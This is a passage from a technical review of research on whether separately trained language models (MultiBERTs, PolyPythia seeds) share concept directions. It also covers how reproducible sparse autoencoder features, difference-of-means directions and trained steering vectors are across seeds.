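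Other professions could help to distinguish the tilt from changes in placement. The tilt would change each profession's score in proportion to the profession's first coordinate. For example, the score of a profession at (−1, 0.5) would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Changes in placement needn't follow this pattern.

The differences could also come from a noisy test. It uses only one sentence per profession, so an odd response to the wording could change a score even if the model's broader representation of gender stayed the same. Tang and Jiang report similar results with "works as" in place of "is", but this doesn't show how closely the two wordings' scores match for individual professions. If those scores correlated at only about 0.60 within one seed, noise from the wording could explain most of the disagreement between seeds.

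Sellam and colleagues directly measured the noise from training the small networks, and it can't explain most of the Winogender variation. Their result doesn't show whether the pretraining seed changed the gender direction, the placement of occupations, or how the models respond to these particular templates.

### Comparing the representations directly

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing concept directions. They trained linear probes for nine tasks, including sentiment, topic and parts of speech, on the five MultiBERTs with intermediate checkpoints. They then took the subspace spanned by each probe's weights and measured the angles between subspaces for the same task in different seeds. The angles were consistently above 80 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular.

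They describe this as high dissimilarity, but they didn't fit an alignment map first. Without one, even a randomly rotated copy of the same model would give angles close to 90 degrees. The result shows that a sentiment probe from one seed can't be used unchanged on another, but not that the two seeds represent sentiment differently.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also retrained the early part of each run from the same starting weights on slightly different data. The angles between the new and original subspaces were only about 60 degrees. They conclude that the starting weights affect the subspaces more than small changes in the data do. This fits the idea that much of the difference is orientation, since the starting weights could largely set the orientation of the space.

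The probes found each kind of information at similar depths across seeds. By the end of training, sentiment was most accessible in higher layers and topic in lower ones. Within a model, the angles between the subspaces for parts of speech and grammatical dependencies were small. Angles between tasks would allow a better comparison of seeds, since a rotation doesn't change them, but the study describes only their overall pattern, not how much they differ from seed to seed.

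Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, tested whether five MultiBERTs were the same except for the order of their units. They matched units in the attention and feed-forward layers of all ten pairs of models, and the average correlation between matched units was at most 0.3. Attention heads matched better when the method allowed them to appear in a different order.

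Verma and Elbayad also averaged the weights of two models, which works better when their units correspond. Reordering the attention and feed-forward units first lowered the averaged model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of almost seven. Reordering the axes of the residual stream made the averaged model worse. This is some evidence that the models don't share a set of axes there, although Verma and Elbayad note that the same reordering has to work for every layer, which makes a good match harder to find.

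Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, used much more flexible maps. They averaged the activations in each sentence and trained an invertible neural network to map one model's averages to another's. Across all 25 models, the distance left after mapping was about 0.02 in the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the last six. Fine-tuning increased it to as much as 0.12 in the deep layers. These figures may exaggerate or understate the difference between layers, because the distance depends on both the size of the activations and how closely they match.

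The nonlinear map also had a lower error than linear regression, at 0.046 against 0.102 on one dataset. This comparison isn't reliable evidence that retrained BERTs differ by more than a linear map. Linear regression should have the lowest training error of any linear map, yet a linear method based on CCA had about half its error on the same training data. The regression may have lacked a constant term, or the distances may not have been on the same scale. Even a good nonlinear fit wouldn't show that two models share parallel offsets, because a nonlinear map may not keep them parallel.

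*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) offers more encouraging evidence. It takes the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream in two MultiBERTs and computes their inner products with each model's own word vectors. This turns each neuron's vector into a list with one entry per word, and the lists are comparable even if one model's space is a rotated version of the other's. Corresponding layers of the two models matched on these lists, but the matching looked random when based on the original vectors. The two runs therefore share structure that isn't visible in their raw coordinates, though a match between whole layers doesn't establish that any particular concept matches.

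Other researchers have used retrained BERTs to evaluate similarity measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the MultiBERTs as part of a benchmark for 24 measures. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) varied the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of a smaller version of BERT and found that CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all did poorly at tracking differences in accuracy on two difficult tests. A high similarity score between models trained from different seeds is therefore weak evidence that the models will behave alike on unusual inputs.

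None of these studies tests whether a gender direction in one MultiBERT corresponds to the gender direction in another, or whether offsets that are parallel in one are parallel in the rest. Existing methods could be used to test this. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), for example, fits a linear classifier to gendered words at each checkpoint of a Dutch BERT and uses its weights as the gender direction. Researchers could do the same for each MultiBERT, align the models using unrelated text, and compare the directions and the positions of professions along them. Repeating the procedure with different example words and sentences would show how much of any disagreement was noise.

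## PolyPythias: ten seeds at each of five model sizes

The PolyPythias are small language models trained ten times at each of five sizes, with checkpoints saved often enough to follow every run from start to finish. Runs of the same size learn linguistic information at about the same points in training, and the larger models' predictions become more alike late in training. But most studies of the suite don't compare concept directions between runs, so they provide more evidence about when a model learns a concept than about whether two models represent it with the same geometry.

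### The suite

Pythia is a family of English language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Unlike BERT, these models predict each token from only the text before it, as most current language models do. The original release had one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which makes fifty runs in total at those sizes. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. It has 154 checkpoints: one before training, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

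A new seed changes both the starting weights and the contents of the training batches. The training software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so two runs train on the same documents but different sequences. As with the MultiBERTs, most comparisons therefore can't separate the two effects. The release includes six extra 160M runs to help separate them, three that vary only the batches and three that vary only the starting weights.

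Even the same seed doesn't reproduce a run exactly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a second run of Pythia-160M with the original starting weights and data order, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. This changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the rounding errors build up. The rerun was only about as close to the original as a model with the same starting weights and a different data order. The measure of closeness was subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data, mainly when the two share starting weights.

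### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight standard benchmarks. Runs of the same size generally reached similar accuracy, although on four of the benchmarks every model did no better than chance. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, c is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

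The early peak is weak evidence that the runs had learned the same things, because by then they had only just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs default to the same wrong answers at first.

Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, are clear outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and both had loss spikes, or sudden jumps in training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues also sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, using statistics of the weights such as their average size and variance. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. The outliers left the usual sequence long before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The states accounted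 for 99% of the variation in final accuracy at 410M and 3% at 160M, where no run failed, so they seem more useful for detecting failed runs than for explaining ordinary differences between seeds.

Those ordinary differences can still affect later fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned all ten runs at each of two sizes in the same way, on a task that requires combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160M and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410M, compared with 0.05 for chance. The ten 410M runs include both outliers, which may explain part of the wider range.

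### What the probes measured

To study the models' activations, van der Wal and colleagues used the method from *Subspace Chronicles*. They trained linear probes for seven tasks: coreference (which words refer to the same thing), grammatical dependencies, named entities, parts of speech, word meanings, sentiment and topic. Each probe reads a weighted average of all the layers, and training chooses the weighting. The loss for a probe with weights θ is its description length,

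L = (average prediction error on the labels) + KL(p(θ) ‖ q(θ))

where p is the distribution that training learns for the probe's weights, and q is a fixed distribution that favours weights near zero. The second term penalises complicated probes, which could otherwise learn to fit the labels even from random activations. A short description length means that a simple probe can recover the information.

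Van der Wal and colleagues report three results for each task. The F1 score, which measures how well the probe classifies, began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The description length, as a fraction of its value for an untrained model, fell over the same period. The angle between the probe's subspaces at consecutive checkpoints grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000, and then shrank to about 20 degrees by the end of training.

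It would be easy to read the last figure as agreement between seeds, but both subspaces come from the same run. Let U and V describe the sentiment subspace at two consecutive checkpoints, so that UᵀV determines the angles between them. If a second run were a copy of the first, rotated throughout by Q, its subspaces would be QU and QV, and

(QU)ᵀ(QV) = UᵀQᵀQV = UᵀV

The angles between checkpoints would be identical in the two runs even if their sentiment directions were perpendicular to each other. The same would hold if the second run arranged its concepts quite differently but changed at the same rate. The result shows that the runs stabilize on the same timetable, but not that they reach the same directions or even the same angles between concepts.

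A direction may still be moving when the angle is 20 degrees. If it turned by 20 degrees ten times, each time towards an unrelated part of a large space, it would end up about 57 degrees from where it began. Some of the 20 degrees may be noise, though, because two probes trained on the same checkpoint wouldn't match perfectly either.

### Direct comparisons between runs

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of two Pythia-160M runs on 627 sentences. For each unit in one run, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated unit in the other, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. The average correlation was 0.30, higher than for any other pair of models they tried. Randomly rotating one model's axes lowered this average only slightly. Across all their pairs, including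 models from different families, rotation lowered the average from 0.27 to 0.25.

The drop was small, but it occurred for every pair, which suggests that separately trained models have a slight preference for the same axes. One possible reason is that the optimiser Adam adjusts each coordinate separately. But most of the correlation survived the rotation, so it must come mainly from broad variation that nearly any set of axes would pick up. A score of 0.30 therefore says little about how well the two geometries would match after a good rotation. (*Polymorphism Is Rotation* fits such rotations between Pythia-70m seeds.)

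*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of a text. Average agreement was 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size but different seeds, 0.97 between a model and its instruction-trained version, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different data. Retraining from a new seed thus seems to change attention more than instruction training does, but the researchers scored the seed pairs on longer texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

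### Predictions that diverge and partly reconverge

The identifiability theorems link a model's geometry to its predictions, so it matters how close the runs' predictions are. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between five of the ten seeds at each size, using 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases.

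| Phase | Approximate steps | What the models are learning | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use context | Rises steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | How to use context better | Falls slowly in larger models |

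The models' prediction error fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs moved closer to the true distribution of the text while moving further from one another. At step 256 they agreed largely because they ignored context and predicted from word frequencies, which are the same for every seed. Once they began to use context, different runs could be partly right in different ways.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged and finished with about as much divergence as before training. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so their 410M sample includes one of the two outliers. That seed is in four of the ten pairs, and the reconvergence at 410M might look stronger without it.

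Fehlauer and colleagues also found the last two phases in the MultiBERTs, whose saved checkpoints do not cover the first two. The slow phase starts at about the same time as induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. The researchers suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two changes happen together.

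The runs' predictions agreed most where the next word was a function word, such as a determiner, pronoun or preposition, and least where it was a noun, verb or adjective. They also agreed more on common tokens than on rare ones, for which predictions from different seeds were further apart at the end of training than at the start. In the 410M models, predictions for nouns were no closer at the end of training than at the start. Predictions for verbs converged more, especially for simple forms such as the past tense.

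Part of this pattern may reflect predictability. Fehlauer and colleagues grouped contexts by the word that actually came next, but the divergence is computed over every word that could have come next. When a context leaves only one plausible continuation, two competent models should make similar predictions, and runs did agree strongly on very predictable tokens. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the main results but didn't include predictability.

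### Which concepts should be stable?

These results suggest that a concept is more likely to be stable if it affects common words in many contexts. Number, tense and grammatical person are therefore better candidates than a specialised topic that mostly affects rare nouns. This is consistent with the theory, since Nielsen and colleagues' guarantee is weakest for directions that hardly affect any score, and Korchinski and colleagues argue that relations shared by many words survive noise best.

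The divergence results don't test this prediction, though, because it is about geometry. Nielsen and colleagues showed that models can have a small KL divergence without having similar geometry, and models with a larger divergence can still share a concept. Suppose one run gives "dog" and "dogs" a probability of 30% each and "cat" and "cats" 10% each, while a second run swaps the two animals' probabilities. If the runs agree on everything else, the KL divergence is 0.44, close to the 0.41 of typical tokens in Fehlauer and colleagues' sample. Yet both runs make the singular and plural of each noun equally likely, so unstable predictions for nouns are compatible with a stable plural direction.

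Gender is harder to judge. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models learned grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, and that a strong preference for male words appeared at the same time. They also found that bias scores varied widely between seeds, but they attribute this more to unreliable benchmarks than to real differences in bias.

### Singular and plural in ten runs

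Grammatical number is the concept researchers have followed most closely across the suite. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how all ten 410M runs choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". The runs' median accuracy on sentence pairs was 96.9% by step 2,000 but fell to 91.7% by the end of training.

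The components behind this behaviour kept changing. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject noun were needed to account for at least half of a run's preference for the correct verb. The count fell from several hundred at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training in the eight stable runs. A few attention heads then carry the information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The most important of these heads was always in the last third of the layers, but the exact layer differed between runs. In six of the ten runs, the most important head at the end of training was different from the one at step 2,000.

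The outliers changed most abruptly. Seed 3 could still choose the right verb after its loss spike, but none of the 12 neurons in its set at step 50,000 were in its final set of 30. A single run can therefore preserve a grammatical distinction while replacing the main neurons that support it.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found that one dimension of a head's output in a larger model, Pythia-1B, accounted for most of the head's effect on agreement. That dimension is a good candidate for a plural direction. But they studied only one run at that size and did not compare such directions across the 410M runs.

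### Five ways for a finding to generalise

The number circuit recurs in some respects and not in others, so asking only whether two runs have "the same" circuit isn't very informative. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott proposes five axes along which a finding might carry over from one model to another.

| Axis | What the two models would share |
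|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components appear |
| Positional | The depth of the components, in absolute or relative terms |
| Relational | How the components interact with others |
| Configurational | A particular structure or region in weight space or activation space |

The number circuit matches well in function but only loosely in position. A shared concept geometry would be a match on the configurational axis, because it concerns how concepts are arranged in activation space.

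Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. He applied this to nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M. The highest score in each model rose sharply around step 1,000, and a single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. Position was less consistent. In the 14M models, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

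The timing agrees across runs, but the agreement is fairly coarse. Twelve of Trott's 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and near the onset each is at about twice the step number of the one before. Curves that start low, rise once and stay high will also correlate strongly even if their details differ. The runs share a learning rate that increases until about step 2,000, so the training schedule may partly determine the timing.

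Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, extended the work to attention heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. Rivière and Trott measured how strongly each head attended from the ambiguous noun to the clarifying word. They also measured how well distances between a noun's activations in two sentences matched people's ratings of how related its meanings were. In all nine 14M seeds they examined, both measures changed sharply at similar training steps, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

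In Rivière and Trott's original sentences, the clarifying word came immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would score highly. When they tested the main 14M model on phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", one of its two key heads attended mostly to "of" rather than "friendly". The two studies may therefore have measured many of the same heads, so this may not be a second, independent example of shared timing. Removing the key heads harmed the main model's handling of ambiguous words more than removing other heads from the same layer, but Rivière and Trott didn't repeat this test across the seeds.

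More complicated abilities vary more in when they appear. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested all fifty runs on tasks such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. Runs of the same size learned the list task at different steps, and some of the smaller models never learned it, though all ten runs did at both 160M and 410M. Each test used a single prompt, which could exaggerate differences in timing. But the probability of the right answer jumped abruptly when a model learned a task, and copying a few heads' attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered much of the improvement. The list task needs both a head that attends to the previous token and one that copies, so two runs could form the first head at the same time and still learn the task thousands of steps apart.

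### The size limit

The largest PolyPythia model has 410 million weights because van der Wal and colleagues chose to use their computing budget for more seeds and checkpoints. They mention another team that trained ten 7-billion-weight models with different seeds but had not released the intermediate checkpoints.

The limit matters because several of these results change with size between 14M and 410M. Larger models reconverge more, form previous-token heads slightly earlier and learn the list task more reliably, so models above 410M may well agree more closely. They may also spread a function over more components. Removing selected heads affected the handling of ambiguous words about 30 times less at 410M than at 14M, which Rivière and Trott think may reflect overlap between heads. If so, individual heads could become harder to match between runs even as the runs' predictions become more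 alike.

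## Directions extracted twice from one fixed model

Models from two training runs can appear to represent a concept differently even when they represent it in the same way, because the method for finding the concept's direction may return a different result each time. Researchers can measure this noise by extracting the direction twice from one model. Both directions lie in the same space, so they can be compared by cosine without an alignment map. The difference between them is the noise floor, and a difference between models means little unless it is larger.

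The noise floor is fairly low for a difference of means computed from enough examples, but much higher for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and for steering vectors trained by gradient descent.

### Matching the features of two sparse autoencoders

An SAE converts an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(Eh + e),  ĥ = Dz + b

Each row of E determines when a feature fires, and the corresponding column of D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. ReLU SAEs usually do this with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the feature strengths to the loss. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

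Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the rows of E and once using the columns of D. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

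By this definition, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

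The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the closest of 33,000 random directions to a given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. But two "shared" directions can still be up to 46 degrees apart, so they aren't necessarily nearly identical.

### Which features reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. The reappearance rate of feature i is

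p(i) = (number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine with i is at least 0.7) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The average rate was about 75%, and relatively few features had rates near the middle of the range. This average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the columns of D and studied a different part of a different model.

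The type of SAE makes a large difference. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
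| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU SAEs matched the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean lower stability.

Allowing more active features made TopK SAEs less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of k, the number of features allowed to be active at once. About 64% of features had matches in both other SAEs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and only 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

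The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the proportion of features with a match also fell, from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 to 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the stable share rose from 42% to 63% at one layer of Pythia-160M and fell from 51% to 32% at another.

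Longer training makes features more stable, but Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% unstable after 10 billion tokens. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well before its features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, but only 2% of features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

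### Why stable features matter more, with one exception

Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

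The training objective probably explains much of this. Missing a direction that carries a lot of variance greatly increases the reconstruction error, so nearly every run learns it. The error rises only slightly when a run misses a rare direction, so whether the run learns it depends more on the starting weights.

Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Div", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Broad concepts such as sentiment may therefore be more reproducible than a typical SAE feature, though this comparison didn't test such concepts individually.

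A feature can have a good description without being reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many had descriptions that accurately predicted when they would fire.

The features with the largest individual effects are an exception. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked GPT-2 features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions. These make a single direction account for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, and a TopK SAE can rebuild that direction in many equally good ways.

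Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the activation (6, 0). One run might learn the feature (1, 0) and give it a strength of 6. Another might learn (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and give each a strength of 5, so that their vertical parts cancel. Each has a cosine of only 0.6 with (1, 0), so neither counts as a match. Removing (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3, −4), so that feature seems important partly because removing it breaks the cancellation.

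An L1 penalty favours the single feature because its strength of 6 is less than the pair's total of 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that matched rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because the features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so random samples contain few of them. Massive activations also don't explain most of the instability. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the top features became much more reproducible, but the share of the whole dictionary that matched stayed between 44% and 68%.

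### One subspace divided in different ways

A group of features can span the same subspace in two SAEs even if the individual features don't match. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues found the r-dimensional subspace that best captured the directions of one SAE's unstable features, then measured how much of a second SAE's unstable directions lay in it. It captured nearly as much as the best r-dimensional subspace fitted to the second SAE's own unstable directions.

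The researchers infer that different seeds often produce different axes within a shared region. But the region is large, since the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of a random vector's squared length. Finding the same region across seeds therefore gives little information about where any particular concept lies.

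Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show more clearly how the mechanism could work. They generated the data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 directions outside the plane in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspaces those features spanned were still more similar between runs than chance would predict.

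Two dictionaries can also divide the same subspace differently through feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one, usually in a larger SAE. In the toy model of man, woman, king and queen, one dictionary could have a royalty feature (1, 0) and a gender feature (0, 1), and rebuild queen from two units of royalty and one of gender. Another could have features for king (1, 0), woman (0, 1) and queen (0.89, 0.45). Both dictionaries span the same plane and rebuild all four words exactly. The second needs only one active feature at a time, but none of its features fires for both woman and queen.

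In a related pattern called absorption, a feature for words that start with L may stop firing on "lion" because a separate lion feature already covers it. In a blog post about Paulo and Belrose's experiments, EleutherAI suggests that the absorbed words may differ between seeds with almost no effect on the loss.

In the toy dictionaries, two features can also point in the same direction but have different meanings. The woman feature has a cosine of 1 with the gender feature, but it doesn't fire for queen. Lim and colleagues found this was uncommon in Pythia-70m, where matched features at k = 64 and 128 fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

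In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effects of removing matched features from image encoders. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and dictionary size. Li's method gave every feature a partner, however poor the match, so some of the failures probably come from features with no real counterpart.

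Researchers who train one SAE on each of two Pythia runs also need to compare two SAEs trained on the same run. If two SAEs trained on one model share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between SAEs from different runs is hardly any evidence that the runs differ.

### Supervised directions from different examples

A difference of means involves no random seed, so the direction varies only with the choice of examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this variation in Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 datasets of contrasting pairs. For most datasets, directions from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a reference direction from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95.

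These figures overstate how closely directions from separate sets of pairs would agree, because the smaller sets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If each pair gives the true direction plus an independent error, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100 pairs, and a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150.

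In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment directions computed from separate sets of messages. They collected 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, covering 25 topics. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic. They used three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, and chose a layer using ten of the topics. They then repeatedly split the other fifteen topics into two groups and computed a sentiment direction from each group. The split-half agreement, r, is the average cosine between the two directions across these splits.

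Each half contains only about 30 pairs, so a direction from all 60 should be more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the agreement between two full-sized sets:

g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

| Language | Split-half agreement, range over four models | Estimated agreement for full-sized sets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.737 to 0.870 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Hausa | 0.589 to 0.762 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Yoruba | 0.101 to 0.399 | 0.18 to 0.57 |

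When Said and colleagues divided the topics in other ways, the order of the languages was the same in all 77 comparisons they could complete. The cause is unclear. The models' tokenisers split Yoruba words into more pieces, but Yoruba also differs from English in many other ways, including how much of it the models probably saw in training.

The estimates show what to expect when comparing directions from two models, A and B. If the true directions were identical after alignment, and the errors were independent, the measured cosine would be about

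√(g(r_A) · g(r_B))

If two runs each have a split-half agreement of 0.4, the expected cosine between their directions is only 0.57 even if they represent sentiment the same way, so a measured value of 0.55 would not be evidence of a difference. Using the same examples for both models may produce similar errors, which could make the cosine higher than this formula predicts.

### When a probe works but its direction doesn't recur

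Probe accuracy is a poor substitute for this test, because a direction that only partly overlaps with the true one can still beat chance. In the smallest Gemma model, the split-half agreement for Yoruba was only 0.101, but a linear probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of messages correctly (chance is 50%). If the two halves' errors are independent, an agreement of 0.101 means each half's direction has a cosine of about 0.32 with the true direction, which may be enough for modest accuracy.

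Said and colleagues also trained probes on separate halves of the topics and compared their weights. In all 23 cases they could test, the probe weights matched less closely than the differences of means did. The sentiment directions from two runs could therefore seem less similar simply because a researcher used probes instead of differences of means.

High agreement can also be misleading. When Said and colleagues averaged AfroLlama's activations over all the tokens in each Yoruba message, one layer had a split-half agreement of 0.943 on the topics used to choose a layer. But the direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones, so it mostly represented length. Said and colleagues excluded layers with this problem, which would be sensible when comparing models too.

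### Steering vectors trained with new seeds

Researchers can also train a steering vector, using gradient descent to find one that produces the behaviour they want when added to the model's activations. This training again involves a random seed, and the resulting vectors can vary a lot. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that made Gemma 3 12B treat a meaningless codename as the name of a particular mathematical function. Five training runs for one function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. These vectors were also unlike the one we might expect, the difference between the model's activations for the real function and for the codename.

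Many vectors can produce the same behaviour if some directions have no effect on the model's output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues this using a linear approximation. Adding α·v to an activation changes the output scores by roughly α·Jv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the second coordinate, (0, 1) and (3, 1) steer it identically, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.32.

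Gradient descent on the behaviour alone would not remove such a difference, because the gradient is zero along directions that have no effect. Any component of the starting vector along those directions would remain. If that component were twice as long as the part that affects behaviour, and unrelated between runs, two equally good vectors would have a cosine of 0.2.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods on two models. The cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the vectors' effects on traits such as formality and sentiment differed little. The effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much, which weakens this evidence.

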